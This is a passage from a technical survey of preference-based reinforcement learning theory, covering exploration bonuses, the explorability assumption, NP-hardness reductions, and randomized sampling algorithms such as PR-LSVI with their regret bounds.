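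After N comparisons with λ = 1, the bonuses for inspection are as follows.

| Comparisons | Trajectory bonus | Sum of the two per-step bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.42 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.41 |

The robot can learn the total reward for inspection from the comparisons, but not how that total is split between scanning and weighing. It doesn't need to know the split, because it cannot do one without the other. This irrelevant uncertainty adds nothing to the trajectory bonus but still increases the summed bonus.

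This can make a learner's regret grow linearly. Suppose inspection lowers the total reward by 0.5, and the learner already estimates this correctly and chooses the option with the highest estimate plus bonus. Sending the parcel straight out scores 0. With the trajectory bonus, inspection scores below 0 after four comparisons and the learner stops choosing it. With the summed bonus, inspection always scores at least −0.5 + 1.41 = 0.91, so the learner keeps inspecting every parcel.

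### Explorability

Chatterji and colleagues make per-step bonuses work by assuming that the learner can test every combination of features. In their problem, each episode gets one label, and the probability that the label is good is the logistic function of ⟨w, φ(τ)⟩, where φ(τ) is the trajectory's feature vector and w is an unknown vector. Comparing a trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory gives a label of the same form, with the difference between their feature vectors in place of φ(τ).

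The optimistic algorithm with the trajectory bonus has regret that grows as √N over N episodes, but finding its policy in each episode may be computationally hard. The efficient version needs further assumptions.

- The features are sums over steps, φ(τ) = Σ φ_h(s_h, a_h).
- Feature vectors from different steps are orthogonal, so in effect each step has its own features.
- There is a constant ω > 0 such that for every vector v of length 1, some policy π has ⟨v, φ(π)⟩ ≥ ω.

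They refer to the last two collectively as explorability. The algorithm takes ω as an input, so the learner must know a lower bound on how well it can explore. Both versions also assume finitely many states and actions, and known bounds on the lengths of w and φ(τ).

The inspection example violates explorability because every policy scores zero in the direction (1, −1), which would separate scanning from weighing. If explorability holds, the learner can collect data in every direction, so the smallest eigenvalue of V can grow without limit and every per-step bonus goes to zero.

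**Finding exploratory policies.** The algorithm begins with a small multiple of the identity matrix and repeatedly finds the direction v in which the matrix is smallest. The products ⟨v, φ_h(s, a)⟩ form an ordinary additive reward. The algorithm runs EULER, a standard method for numerical rewards, to find policies that score at least ω/2 on this reward. It then estimates their average features and adds the outer product to the matrix. It stops when the smallest eigenvalue has doubled. Each iteration multiplies the determinant by more than 3/2, so the number of iterations is at most order d, up to logarithmic factors.

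**Balancing exploration and regret.** In episode t, the learner runs a random one of these exploratory policies with probability 1/t^(1/3). Otherwise it runs the policy that looks best with the per-step bonuses. The exploratory episodes cost regret of order N^(2/3). They also keep the summed bonus close to the trajectory bonus, because of the inequality

Σ ‖φ_h(s_h, a_h)‖ ≤ √(H · λ_max/λ_min) · ‖φ(τ)‖,

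where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of V and the norms again use V⁻¹. The proof needs the features of different steps to be orthogonal. After t episodes, λ_max is at most of order t and λ_min is at least of order t^(2/3), so the square root grows as t^(1/6). The trajectory bonuses add up to about √N, and the extra factor raises this to N^(2/3) as well. Exploring less often would reduce the first cost but increase the second.

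Including the main constants, the leading term of the regret is

(√(κH) · d/ω) · (d³ + B^(3/2)) · N^(2/3),

up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the length of w. An average regret of ε therefore takes a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε³ instead of 1/ε². For ε = 0.01 this is a hundred times as many, before we compare the other factors.

Even with per-step bonuses, the objective is not additive, because the learner maximises the probability of a good label, which is a logistic function of a sum. Chatterji and colleagues therefore add three running totals to the state: the estimated reward, the feature bonus and the transition bonus. A trajectory bonus would require tracking the whole d-dimensional feature sum, but the per-step bonuses require only their totals.

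The algorithm rounds each total to one of about 12H²ζ/ε values, where ζ bounds the totals and ε is now the permitted planning error. The table therefore has about S(12H²ζ/ε)³ entries per step, which is polynomial but very large. For the three-step conveyor with ζ = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 2.5 billion entries per step, although there are only 64 deterministic policies that depend on step and state. A learner that maximises total reward instead of a success probability would not need this table, because planning for an additive reward with additive bonuses requires no extra memory.

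*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) replaces the two labels, good and bad, with K grades. If the probabilities of the grades depend on K − 1 linear scores, the same kind of planning needs a running total for each score, so the table grows exponentially with K.

### Why explorability is restrictive

Some environments satisfy the explorability assumption. For the packing robot, suppose we scale the features so that each step contributes ±1/√H. For any unit vector v, the robot can choose the sign of v_h at every step, which gives a score of Σ|v_h|/√H. This is at least 1/√H, so explorability holds with ω = 1/√H. The learner can then explore in polynomial time, but the initial search for exploratory policies alone takes on the order of H⁶ episodes, or 64 million for H = 20, ignoring constants and logarithms.

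Wu and Sun call the explorability assumption restrictive, and an example from Chatterji and colleagues shows why. In their tabular encoding, each combination of step, state and action has its own feature, so every trajectory has exactly one feature from step 1 and one from step 2. If v has the same positive value on all step 1 features, the negative of that value on all step 2 features, and zero elsewhere, every trajectory scores zero. Explorability therefore fails whenever an episode has at least two steps.

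We could remove this redundancy by dropping some features, but the transitions create others. On the conveyor, the probability of a jam at step 2 is always half the probability of working fast at step 1. So a direction with weight 1 on the features for a jammed line at step 2 and −½ on the feature for fast work at step 1 has an average score of zero under every policy. Individual trajectories still vary in this direction, since a fast first step scores ½ if the line jams and −½ if it does not. Data could therefore distinguish these features, but the assumption still fails because it concerns averages.

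Wu and Sun's algorithm avoids both the assumption and the bonus by adding random noise to the estimated reward. The reward remains additive, so value iteration still applies.

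## Whether the learning problem itself is hard

Finding the pair of policies with the largest bonus is NP-hard, but this does not show that learning from comparisons is hard, because a learner may not need that pair. In tabular and linear MDPs with additive rewards, the learner does not need to find it. Planning itself can be NP-hard when rewards are trajectory-level, and in those cases no algorithm can learn efficiently, however it chooses its comparisons.

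### A hard step and a hard problem

A learning problem is hard only if no polynomial-time algorithm can find a near-optimal policy, so an NP-hard step in one algorithm does not show that the problem is hard. When a problem is hard even though a small number of comparisons would contain enough information to find such a policy, theorists call this a computational–statistical gap.

The packing robot's learning problem is not hard, although one way of solving it includes a hard step. Finding the most informative pair of policies can require solving Max-Cut, but the robot can avoid that search by testing one step at a time, which takes more comparisons. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoid the same search in more general environments by drawing a random reward vector and planning for it. The distinction between a hard problem and an inefficient algorithm also matters for numerical rewards. Kane,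 Lovett and colleagues (2022) note in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* that earlier attempts at hardness results for large state spaces had only shown specific algorithms to be inefficient.

To prove that a problem is hard, we have to treat the learner as a black box and show that any efficient learner could be used to solve an NP-hard problem efficiently. One way is to use the learner for planning, which means finding a good policy when we know the reward and can simulate the environment. We run the learner as if the reward were unknown and answer each comparison of τ and τ' ourselves, choosing τ with probability σ(r(τ) − r(τ')). If the learner works, it returns a near-optimal policy. An efficient learner therefore gives us an efficient planner, so learning is NP-hard wherever planning is.

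*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) proves a version of this for learners with low regret. The proof picks one round of the simulation at random and keeps its action, which is probably close to optimal because the average regret is small. In the paper's bandit problems, the learner's hypothesis only restricts the possible outcomes of each action, and an adversary picks among them. If the actions and the outcomes each form a ball, the paper's learner runs in polynomial time and has regret of order √T. If the actions form a cube instead, learning is NP-hard.

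The proof for the cube also uses Max-Cut. An action's value increases with a norm, and maximising this norm over the cube gives a maximum cut. The packing robot's pair bonus was also a norm over a cube, but it only guided exploration, so the learner could explore in another way. In Kosoy and Pathak's problem, the norm determines the reward, so every good learner has to maximise it.

Such results need a careful definition of efficiency. Kosoy and Pathak require regret of at most a polynomial in the size of the problem times T^(1−α), for some fixed α > 0. They point out that requiring only sublinear regret and a running time polynomial in T is too weak, because a learner could choose actions arbitrarily until T is exponentially large in the size of the problem, and by then an exponential search would count as polynomial in T.

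### A reward that encodes satisfiability

Suppose the packing robot's customer accepts a parcel only if the robot's choices meet every condition on a known list. Each condition names three steps, for example "+ at step 1, or − at step 4, or + at step 7". The reward is 1 for an accepted parcel and 0 otherwise. If we read + as true and − as false, each trajectory is a truth assignment for H variables, and the list of conditions is a logical formula. Deciding whether any assignment satisfies such a formula is 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem.

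An efficient learner would solve 3-SAT as follows.

1. Take any formula and run the learner on the robot with that formula as the list of conditions.
2. For each comparison, check both trajectories against the formula. Prefer an accepted trajectory to a rejected one with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and toss a fair coin if both are accepted or both are rejected.
3. Run the policy that the learner returns, and check whether its trajectory satisfies the formula.

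If the formula is satisfiable, the best policy has value 1, and a policy within ¼ of this produces a satisfying assignment in at least three quarters of its runs. If the formula is not satisfiable, the check never succeeds. Running an efficient learner and checking the assignment its policy produces would therefore be a randomised polynomial-time method that never wrongly answers "yes" and answers "yes" to a satisfiable formula with probability at least ½. Problems with such methods form the class RP, so an efficient learner would imply NP = RP, which almost no researcher believes.

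The obstacle is computation rather than lack of data. A learner with unlimited computing power needs no comparisons, because it knows the formula and can try all 2^H assignments. If it did not know whether the customer likes or dislikes parcels that meet the conditions, it could make 11 comparisons between a trajectory that satisfies the formula and one that does not, and the majority answer would be right about 95% of the time. The example also meets the assumptions of Dueling RL with a single feature, which records whether the trajectory satisfies the formula, so the regret bound κd√T holds with d = 1 and κ = 5.09.

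The argument is worst-case and assumes that the learner must handle every formula. A real customer's conditions might be easy to satisfy. The argument also assumes that the returned policy runs in polynomial time. Otherwise the learner could return the instruction "try every assignment" and leave the search to the robot.

A stronger objection is that the feature contains the whole formula, so the learner has almost nothing to learn. We can avoid this with simple features that are the same for every evaluator. For each pair of steps, let one feature be 1 if the robot makes different choices at the two steps and 0 otherwise. This gives H(H−1)/2 features, and the unknown vector θ encodes the evaluator's tastes. For any graph with H nodes, let the entry of θ be 1/H² for each pair joined by an edge and 0 for every other pair. The reward of a trajectory is then the number of edges it cuts, divided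 by H².

Dueling RL needs on the order of H⁸ comparisons here, up to logarithmic factors, which is still polynomial. With suitable bounds on θ, κ is below 4.3 for every H. A policy within 1/(3H²) of the best value produces a maximum cut in at least two thirds of its runs, because a cut even one edge short of the maximum loses 1/H² in value. So learning is still hard even if every feature depends on only two steps. The distance between those steps matters, though, because if they were always adjacent, the planner could add the previous choice to the state and use value iteration.

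Giving the learner a planner for additive rewards would not help, because the rewards in these two examples are not additive. A planner for arbitrary trajectory-level rewards would solve either example in one call, but it could not run in polynomial time unless NP = RP. Wu and Sun doubted that efficient planning for such rewards is possible in general, and under the same condition these examples show that it is not.

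### When fitting and planning are both easy

In these examples, the difficulty lies in planning. With additive rewards, planning by value iteration and estimation by logistic regression are both easy. But Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* that a learning problem is not always easy when its planning and estimation are.

The construction is a bandit problem in which the learner tries one action at a time and sees its exact reward. The actions are a special action ⋆, all 2ⁿ assignments to n variables, and the numbers from 1 to 2ⁿ. The reward depends on a hidden formula and a hidden number c.

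| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
| ⋆ | a number between ¼ and ½ whose digits encode the formula |
| the first satisfying assignment | c/2ⁿ⁺¹ |
| the number c | 1 |
| anything else | 0 |

The class also contains reward functions without a hidden number, where every action except ⋆ earns 0.

Two queries are enough to identify the best action. The learner tries ⋆, reads the formula, finds the first satisfying assignment by brute force, and tries that assignment. It learns c from the reward. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, or the assignment earns 0, the best action is ⋆.

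The step between the two queries takes exponential time, and Brukhim and colleagues prove that no other method avoids this unless RP = NP. They run the learner on an arbitrary formula and answer its queries as if there were no hidden number. These answers are correct until the learner tries a satisfying assignment or guesses the hidden number c. With m queries, it guesses c with probability at most m/2ⁿ, which is negligible. A learner that usually finds the best action must therefore usually try a satisfying assignment first, which solves 3-SAT.

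Yet the usual subroutines are fast for this class.

- Finding a reward function that fits all past observations takes time of order n².
- Predicting rewards one at a time is just as fast, and the squared errors add up to at most 3 over any number of rounds.
- Finding the best action for a given function only requires reading c from its description.

The hard part of preference-based learning is choosing which policies to compare next. Additive rewards are easy to estimate and to plan for, but proving that they are easy to learn also requires an efficient algorithm for choosing the comparisons.

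The original construction relies on exact rewards, because a single reward value reveals the whole formula, while a comparison gives only one noisy bit. Brukhim and colleagues remark that the result can be extended to Gaussian noise of constant size if the number of queries rises to n², up to logarithmic factors.

A similar change works for Bradley–Terry comparisons, although this is our derivation, not one of their theorems. We give each bit of the formula its own action, with reward ½ if the bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. Against an action whose reward is known to be 0, this action wins 62% of the time if the bit is 1 and 50% if it is 0, so repeated comparisons reveal the bit. We spread the bits of c over separate actions in the same way, but these give a reward only when combined with the first satisfying assignment. The formula has about n² log n bits, so the number of comparisons stays polynomial.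 The hardness proof still works because we can compute every reward the learner needs until it finds a satisfying assignment, unless it guesses c.

### Additive rewards in large state spaces

A problem with an additive reward can still be hard if the number of states is exponential. For instance, including all past choices in the state would make the reward in the satisfiability example additive, but it would also create about 2^H states. In such environments, theorists assume some structure that lets the learner generalise between states.

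Kane and colleagues study one of the weakest such assumptions known to make learning possible with few samples. It requires the best expected reward V*(s) from state s onwards and the corresponding Q-value Q*(s, a) to both be linear in d known features. Earlier work had shown that the number of samples needed is then polynomial in d, regardless of the number of states. Kane and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this learning problem unless NP = RP, even with deterministic transitions and two actions. They describe this as the first computational–statistical gap in reinforcement learning with function approximation.

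The proof turns a formula with v variables into an environment. Each state contains a truth assignment and the number of steps taken so far. The agent sees the first clause that the assignment fails, and each of its three actions flips one of the variables in that clause. A small modification reduces the three actions to two. The formula has at most one satisfying assignment, and the problem is known to remain hard under this restriction. If a satisfying assignment exists, at least one of the three variables must have a different value in it, so some action always brings the agent closer to it.

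The episode ends at the solution or after H steps. The agent then receives a reward of 1 with probability

(1 − (l + D)/(H + v))^r,

where l is the number of steps taken, D is the number of variables that differ from the solution, and r is a parameter of the construction. This formula gives the optimal value of every state, not just the last ones. It is a polynomial of degree r in the unknown solution, so it is linear in at most 2v^r features.

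Kane and colleagues set H = v^r. An agent that goes straight to the solution is then rewarded almost every time, while one that runs out of steps almost never is. For v = 10 and r = 4, there are at most 20,000 features, and the probability of a reward at the last step is at most about 10⁻¹². Even after d² = 400 million episodes that reach the last step, the chance of having seen a reward there is below 0.0005. We can therefore simulate the environment without knowing the solution by always giving a reward of 0 at the last step. This almost never changes what the learner observes, and if the learner finds a good policy, that policy leads to the solution.

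*Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) later strengthened this result by proving a lower bound on running time that is exponential in the number of features and the horizon. The bound assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis, that even randomised algorithms need exponential time for 3-SAT. This assumption is stronger than NP ≠ RP.

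Assuming that more value functions are linear might make the learning problem tractable. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, assume that every policy in a given set has a linear value function, and require the learner to do about as well as the best policy in the set. If the set contains all policies, efficient algorithms exist for a learner that can query a simulator at any state and action. Karimi and Tan consider smaller sets, with the same simulator.

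- One set contains greedy policies, which take the action with the highest score under some linear scoring rule. Getting within 0.05 of the best one is NP-hard.
- The other contains softmax policies, which choose actions at random and favour higher scores. Under the exponential time hypothesis, the running time must grow almost exponentially in d^(1/3).

### What carries over to comparisons

All of these results about large state spaces concern numerical rewards. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) treats comparisons as weaker supervision than a numerical outcome for each trajectory, so we should expect learning from them to be at least as hard. To prove this, we must show that a learner with access to rewards can generate the comparisons itself, since it could then solve the reward problem with any efficient algorithm for comparisons.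 Whether the learner can generate them depends on the noise model.

**Linear preferences.** If each trajectory earns a total reward of 0 or 1, the learner can turn rewards into preferences using the conversion behind the lower bound for PbOP. The conversion needs only one reward per trajectory. It selects the trajectory with the higher reward and breaks ties with a coin toss.

Under Bradley–Terry preferences, a trajectory with mean reward p must beat one with mean reward q with probability σ(p − q). The learner doesn't know p or q and sees only random rewards of zero or one, but it can still pick the winner with exactly this probability if it can draw several rewards for the same trajectory.

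1. Pick one of the two trajectories with probability ½ each.
2. Draw a number N from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, and collect N fresh rewards for that trajectory.
3. If all N rewards are 1, or if N = 0, report this trajectory as preferred. Otherwise start again.

A trajectory with mean reward p passes the test in step 3 with probability Σ e⁻¹pᴺ/N! = e^(p−1). The first trajectory therefore wins with probability e^p/(e^p + e^q), which equals σ(p − q). One comparison uses at most e ≈ 2.7 rewards on average. This construction is again derived here, since the hardness papers do not discuss comparisons.

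With deterministic transitions, the learner can get fresh rewards by repeating the same actions, so the result of Kane and colleagues also holds for Bradley–Terry comparisons. This also follows directly from their environment. As long as no trajectory reaches the solution, all mean rewards are nearly zero and the answers are almost exactly fair coin tosses, which the learner can simulate. With random transitions, the learner may be unable to repeat a trajectory, and this method then requires a way to draw its reward again.

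**Noiseless preferences.** An evaluator who always prefers the higher mean reward would notice a difference of 10⁻¹². In Kane and colleagues' environment, this evaluator would reveal which of two final assignments is closer to the solution. We could not simulate those answers without knowing the solution, so their proof does not apply to noiseless preferences. The satisfiability example does, because we can compute the reward of any trajectory in it exactly.

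The conversion only transfers hardness. An efficient algorithm for numerical rewards may use the reward at every step, which comparisons do not reveal.

### Which oracles a learner needs

Many algorithms for large state spaces rely on an oracle that fits a function to data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this oracle takes little computation for linear models, while training a neural network often works but has no worst-case guarantee.

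Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, look for the weakest oracle that suffices for efficient learning. An oracle is necessary if any efficient learner can be used to implement it, so assuming the oracle exists is no stronger than assuming an efficient learner exists. They study block MDPs, where the agent sees a complex observation, such as a camera image, that depends on one of a few hidden states. The goal is to find policies that reach every hidden state about as often as possible. They consider two kinds of prediction problem.

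- In one-context regression, the oracle predicts a quantity from one observation, such as the future reward.
- In two-context regression, it predicts a quantity from a pair of observations, such as how likely one is to follow the other.

When every episode must start from the beginning, two-context regression is both necessary and sufficient, under a mild condition on the function class. If the learner can return to any observation it has seen, one-context regression is sufficient and nearly necessary. For low-rank MDPs, which include block MDPs, Rohatgi and Foster give cryptographic evidence that the equivalent of one-context regression is not sufficient, even if the learner can return to earlier observations.

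We can apply the same test to the oracles in preference-based learning. The planning oracle is necessary, because we can turn any efficient learner into a planner by answering its comparisons ourselves. The packing robot's learner does well without an oracle for the most informative pair of policies, so that oracle is unnecessary. If we assume it anyway, an easy problem can appear to require an NP-hard subroutine.

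For numerical rewards, some algorithms also need few oracle calls. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency*, Hu, Qian and Simchi-Levi (2026) use one oracle to estimate the environment and another to plan. In tabular MDPs they obtain regret of order √T with about H log log T calls to each oracle, regardless of the number of states and actions. In linear MDPs the same number of calls gives regret of order T^(3/4). The planning oracle has to maximise the value plus a logarithmic term that encourages exploration, so plain value iteration is not enough. No such result can hold for every class of reward functions, because in Brukhim and colleagues' example learning is hard even though estimation and maximisation are easy.

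### Where each class of models stands

In tabular and linear MDPs with additive rewards, only some algorithms require the computationally hard step. Randomised methods avoid it and need only a planner, though their guarantees still depend on κ.

Some problems with additive rewards and richer function classes are provably hard, such as those with linear V* and Q*. For many others, the known algorithms are intractable, but nobody has shown that tractable ones cannot exist. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) describes the algorithms for several general frameworks as typically intractable.

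Such gaps sometimes close, as in the case of linear Bellman completeness, the assumption that a step of value iteration turns every linear function into another linear function. This assumption covers linear MDPs and some other environments. Algorithms that need few samples have existed since 2020, but they search a version space by solving a nonconvex problem at each step. The usual exploration bonuses do not help because they are not linear in the features and so break the assumption. Researchers later found polynomial-time algorithms, first for environments where every feature direction is reachable and then for environments with a constant number of actions.

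*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) removed both restrictions for environments with deterministic transitions. Its algorithm replaces the version space with a small set of policies whose features span those of all others, and builds this set one step of the episode at a time. Another algorithm, *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026), runs in polynomial time for deterministic transitions when the value functions of all policies are linear. Both algorithms learn from numerical rewards, so a version that learns from comparisons would need its own proof.

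**Trajectory-level rewards.** No polynomial-time algorithm can handle all trajectory-level rewards unless NP = RP, even if the environment is tabular, the transitions are known and the reward is linear in a polynomial number of simple features. Special cases such as the penalty for ever jamming the conveyor are easy, because planning for them needs only a short summary of the past.

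## Replacing optimism with random noise

Wu and Sun's algorithm was the first for learning from comparisons to combine sublinear regret with polynomial running time, which it does without searching for an optimistic policy. In every round it adds random noise to the estimated reward and plans as if the result were the true reward. The noisy reward is optimistic by chance often enough to keep regret low. The method needs more data than optimistic methods do, and its proven bounds are far too large to be useful in practice.

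### One random reward per round

Suppose first that the learner knows the transitions. It has an estimate θ̂, a design matrix V and a confidence ellipsoid of radius β. It draws a vector z of d independent standard normal numbers and sets

θ̃ = θ̂ + β V^(−1/2) z.

The learner then runs the best policy for the reward vector θ̃. This vector assigns one number to each state-action pair, so the reward is additive and value iteration finds the policy in a single call. Some of the numbers may be negative or larger than 1, which value iteration can handle.

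The matrix V^(−1/2) makes the noise large where data are scarce. For two policies with feature difference x, the noise changes their estimated difference in value by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation β‖x‖_{V⁻¹}, where ‖x‖_{V⁻¹} is the pair bonus. An optimistic algorithm adds all of β‖x‖_{V⁻¹} to one policy's estimated lead over another, while the random reward adds a random multiple of it, which can be negative.

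The robot that can inspect a parcel or send it straight out shows why random noise works better than a bonus for every step. With per-step bonuses, the robot kept inspecting every parcel because it could never separate the reward for scanning from the reward for weighing. The table shows what happens with random noise if β = 1, λ = 1 and the learner already has the correct estimate of −0.5 for inspection.

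| Comparisons | Noise in the reward for scanning | Noise in the total for inspection | Chance of inspecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 14% |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.10 | below 0.0001% |

The noise columns give standard deviations. The noise for scanning alone stays large, as the per-step bonus did. But after 100 comparisons, the noise terms for scanning and weighing have a correlation of −0.99, so they almost cancel in the total. Bonuses can't cancel this way because they are always positive.

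Noise in directions that comparisons can never test is harmless for the same reason. On the conveyor, this noise adds the same constant to every reward, so the plan doesn't change.

### How often a random reward is optimistic

Fix a policy π' as the comparator. For any reward vector θ, let

Δ(θ) = max ⟨θ, φ(π) − φ(π')⟩, over all policies π,

which is the lead of the best policy over π' if θ is the true reward. The random reward is optimistic if Δ(θ̃) is at least Δ(θ*), where θ* is the true parameter. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that, whenever the ellipsoid contains θ*, this happens with probability at least 1/(4√(eπ)) ≈ 0.086 (here π is the number 3.14…). They adapt an argument that Abeille and Lazaric published in 2017 for linear bandits.

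1. Δ is a maximum of linear functions, so it is convex.
2. After a change of coordinates, the ellipsoid becomes a ball of radius 1 around the origin and the noise becomes the standard normal vector z. A convex function on a ball has a maximum at some point u on the surface.
3. At u, the function cannot increase along the surface, so its slope points straight outwards (or is zero). A convex function lies above its tangent, so every point beyond the plane that touches the ball at u has a value at least as high as u. These are the points with ⟨u, z⟩ ≥ 1.
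4. The number ⟨u, z⟩ has a standard normal distribution, because u has length 1. It exceeds 1 with probability 0.159, and 1/(4√(eπ)) is a convenient lower bound on this.

Finding u requires maximising a convex function, which is the hard step in the optimistic algorithms. The random learner doesn't need to find u, because its noise lands on the far side of the plane about one time in six wherever u is.

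The bound does not depend on the number of features or policies, and it can be pessimistic. One example is the packing robot before any comparisons, with an estimate of zero and any deterministic policy as the comparator. The probability that Δ(θ̃) reaches the largest value of Δ in the ellipsoid is exactly 0.159 with one step, 0.21 with two, and about 0.65 with ten, because there are many more ways for some policy to look good.

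A fixed probability of optimism is enough for low regret. If π_t is the best policy for θ̃, its shortfall in value is

[Δ(θ*) − Δ(θ̃)] + ⟨θ̃ − θ*, φ(π_t) − φ(π')⟩.

The last term is an estimation error of at most the distance between θ̃ and θ* times the pair bonus of π_t and π'. The term in square brackets is zero or negative if θ̃ is optimistic. Otherwise the learner may have overlooked a good policy. But the same data could have produced an optimistic draw in that round, which would have led the learner to run a policy with a large pair bonus if much remained to be learned. The proof bounds the loss by the average pair bonus over the optimistic draws. These make up at least a fraction p = 0.086 of all draws, so their average is at most 1/p ≈ 12 times the overall average. The elliptical potential argument then bounds the sum of the pair bonuses, as it does for optimistic algorithms.

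Besides this constant, randomness adds a factor of √d to the regret bound. To have a standard deviation of β in every direction, the noise must have a typical length of β√d, so θ̃ usually lies well outside the ellipsoid and the estimation error grows by the same factor. The learner therefore needs d times as many rounds to reach the same average regret. The search along the columns of V^(−1/2) also has this extra factor, but it takes 2d planning calls per round instead of one. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues regard the extra √d as inherent to this kind of sampling. They note that Abeille and others removed it in 2025 for certain linear bandits, under assumptions that do not directly apply to preference-based learning.

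### Earlier sampling algorithms

Planning for a randomly drawn model is called posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling after a 1933 paper by William Thompson. In its original form, the learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible models, and updates it with the data to obtain a posterior. In each round it draws a model from the posterior and follows the policy that would be best if that model were true. The probability that it chooses a given policy is therefore the posterior probability that the policy is best.

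Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to comparisons in tabular MDPs. Their algorithm, DPS, draws two models independently, plans for each by value iteration, and compares one trajectory from each policy. Updating the transition model only requires counting, because the learner sees every transition. DPS estimates rewards by linear regression on the differences in how often the two trajectories visited each state-action pair. It then draws a reward from a normal distribution centered on that estimate, with covariance proportional to the inverse design matrix.

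The usual proofs for linear bandits did not work for comparisons. In a bandit, every action that causes regret also reveals something about its own reward. With comparisons, both trajectories cause regret, but the learner gets information only about their difference, so it learns nothing from comparing two identical trajectories, even if both are bad.

Novoseller and colleagues therefore track the information that each comparison provides about which policy is best. They divide the squared regret of a round by this information and show that the ratio is eventually at most SA/2. The total information available is limited, because there are at most A^(SH) deterministic policies and the uncertainty about which of them is best is at most SH log A. A learner that loses much in a round must therefore also learn much, and it can't do this indefinitely. The resulting regret is

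S√(2AT log A),

where T counts single actions instead of rounds. To their knowledge this was the first regret guarantee in preference-based reinforcement learning.

The guarantee has three limitations. It is asymptotic, so it describes how fast regret eventually grows but does not bound regret after any given number of rounds. It averages over the prior, so regret could be much higher in an environment the prior treats as unlikely. The proof also assumes a linear link between reward differences and preference probabilities.

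With simulated evaluators, DPS performed almost as well as a version of posterior sampling that receives the numerical reward of every step, and it clearly outperformed an older method that explores by taking random actions. One test used RiverSwim, a chain of six states where a small reward is easy to find and a larger one requires persistence. Most variants of DPS did best there when the evaluators' answers were slightly noisy. Almost noiseless answers made it harder for the learner to leave the easy reward.

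Efroni and colleagues used sampling to avoid the convex maximisation in their optimistic algorithm for trajectory feedback. The sampling algorithm adds random noise to the estimated reward and solves an ordinary MDP with the result. When the transitions are unknown, it combines the random reward with an optimistic estimate of the transitions. Drawing the reward then takes the most computation, and they also give a faster way to draw it.

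### PR-LSVI step by step

Wu and Sun's guarantee holds in the worst case and for any number of rounds. Their algorithm, Preference-based and Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration (PR-LSVI), works in linear MDPs, which include tabular MDPs.

1. Estimate θ̂ by maximum likelihood from the comparisons requested so far.
2. Draw a random reward vector θ̃ around θ̂, with covariance σ_r² V⁻¹. The design matrix V contains the feature differences of whole trajectories, and only for rounds in which the learner requested a comparison.
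3. Work backwards from the last step, using least squares to predict the value of the next state from φ(s, a), and add noise to each fit.
4. Where the learner has little data about a state-action pair, replace the prediction by the largest possible future reward.
5. Run the resulting policy and the policy from the previous round, one episode each.
6. Request a comparison only if random rewards tend to disagree about the two trajectories.

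The third step replaces the sum over next states in ordinary value iteration. In a linear MDP, the average value of the next state is a linear function of φ(s, a), whatever the value function is. The learner therefore fits only d numbers for each step of the episode, even if there are infinitely many states. The noise for this fit comes from a separate design matrix for each step h, built from the features of the individual state-action pairs visited at that step. Per-step uncertainty is appropriate because the learner observes every transition, although it gets feedback about rewards only for whole trajectories.

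The random reward changes every round, and so do the values that the least-squares fits must predict. The learner therefore has to re-evaluate the next states in all its past data each round. The computation in round t grows roughly in proportion to t, but for the logistic link it remains polynomial in d, H, A and t.

A linear prediction can be far too high or too low in a direction with few data, and noise makes this worse. Errors at one step also enter the predictions for all earlier steps. PR-LSVI therefore truncates predictions based on the norm of φ(s, a) under the inverse design matrix of step h. If the norm is above a threshold α_U, the algorithm sets the future value to H − h, the most that the remaining steps can yield. If the norm is below α_U/2, it uses the prediction unchanged, and in between it mixes the two so that the value changes continuously. The more common method, clipping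 every prediction to the possible range, would bias the noise and break the proof.

Using the previous policy as the comparator helps the proof in two ways. First, the comparator does not depend on the current round's noise, so the noise in its direction is normally distributed and the argument for optimism applies. Second, the comparators are the new policies shifted by one round, so the two sequences have almost the same total regret and the proof only has to bound one of them. Wu and Sun also see a practical advantage over earlier systems that drew both trajectories from the same policy, because those trajectories became too similar as the policy became more deterministic.

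The reward noise and the transition noise must both be favourable for a round to be optimistic. They are independent, and each is favourable with probability at least 0.159, so both are favourable with probability at least 0.159² ≈ 0.025, or about one round in 40. Wu and Sun define optimism by the lead over the comparator because comparisons cannot guarantee an accurate estimate of a single policy's value.

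**When to ask.** To decide whether a comparison is worthwhile, the algorithm considers two reward vectors θ₀ and θ₁ drawn independently from the distribution in step 2. Let x be the feature difference of the two trajectories. The algorithm requests a comparison if the average of

|⟨θ₀ − θ₁, x⟩|

exceeds a threshold ε. A learner can estimate this average by drawing many pairs of reward vectors. For normal noise there is also an exact formula, (2σ_r/√π)·‖x‖ in the norm of V⁻¹ (again with π as the number). So the rule amounts to asking only when the bonus of the two trajectories is large enough. Unlike older methods, which search a version space for disagreement, this rule needs only random draws.

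### Regret against the number of comparisons

Let γ = √(κ + B²), where B bounds the length of θ* and the features are scaled so that every trajectory's feature vector has length at most 1. With high probability, and up to constants and logarithms, the regret of PR-LSVI over T rounds is at most

ε√d·T + d³H^(5/2)γ·√T + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³,

and the number of comparisons is at most d⁴γ⁴/ε².

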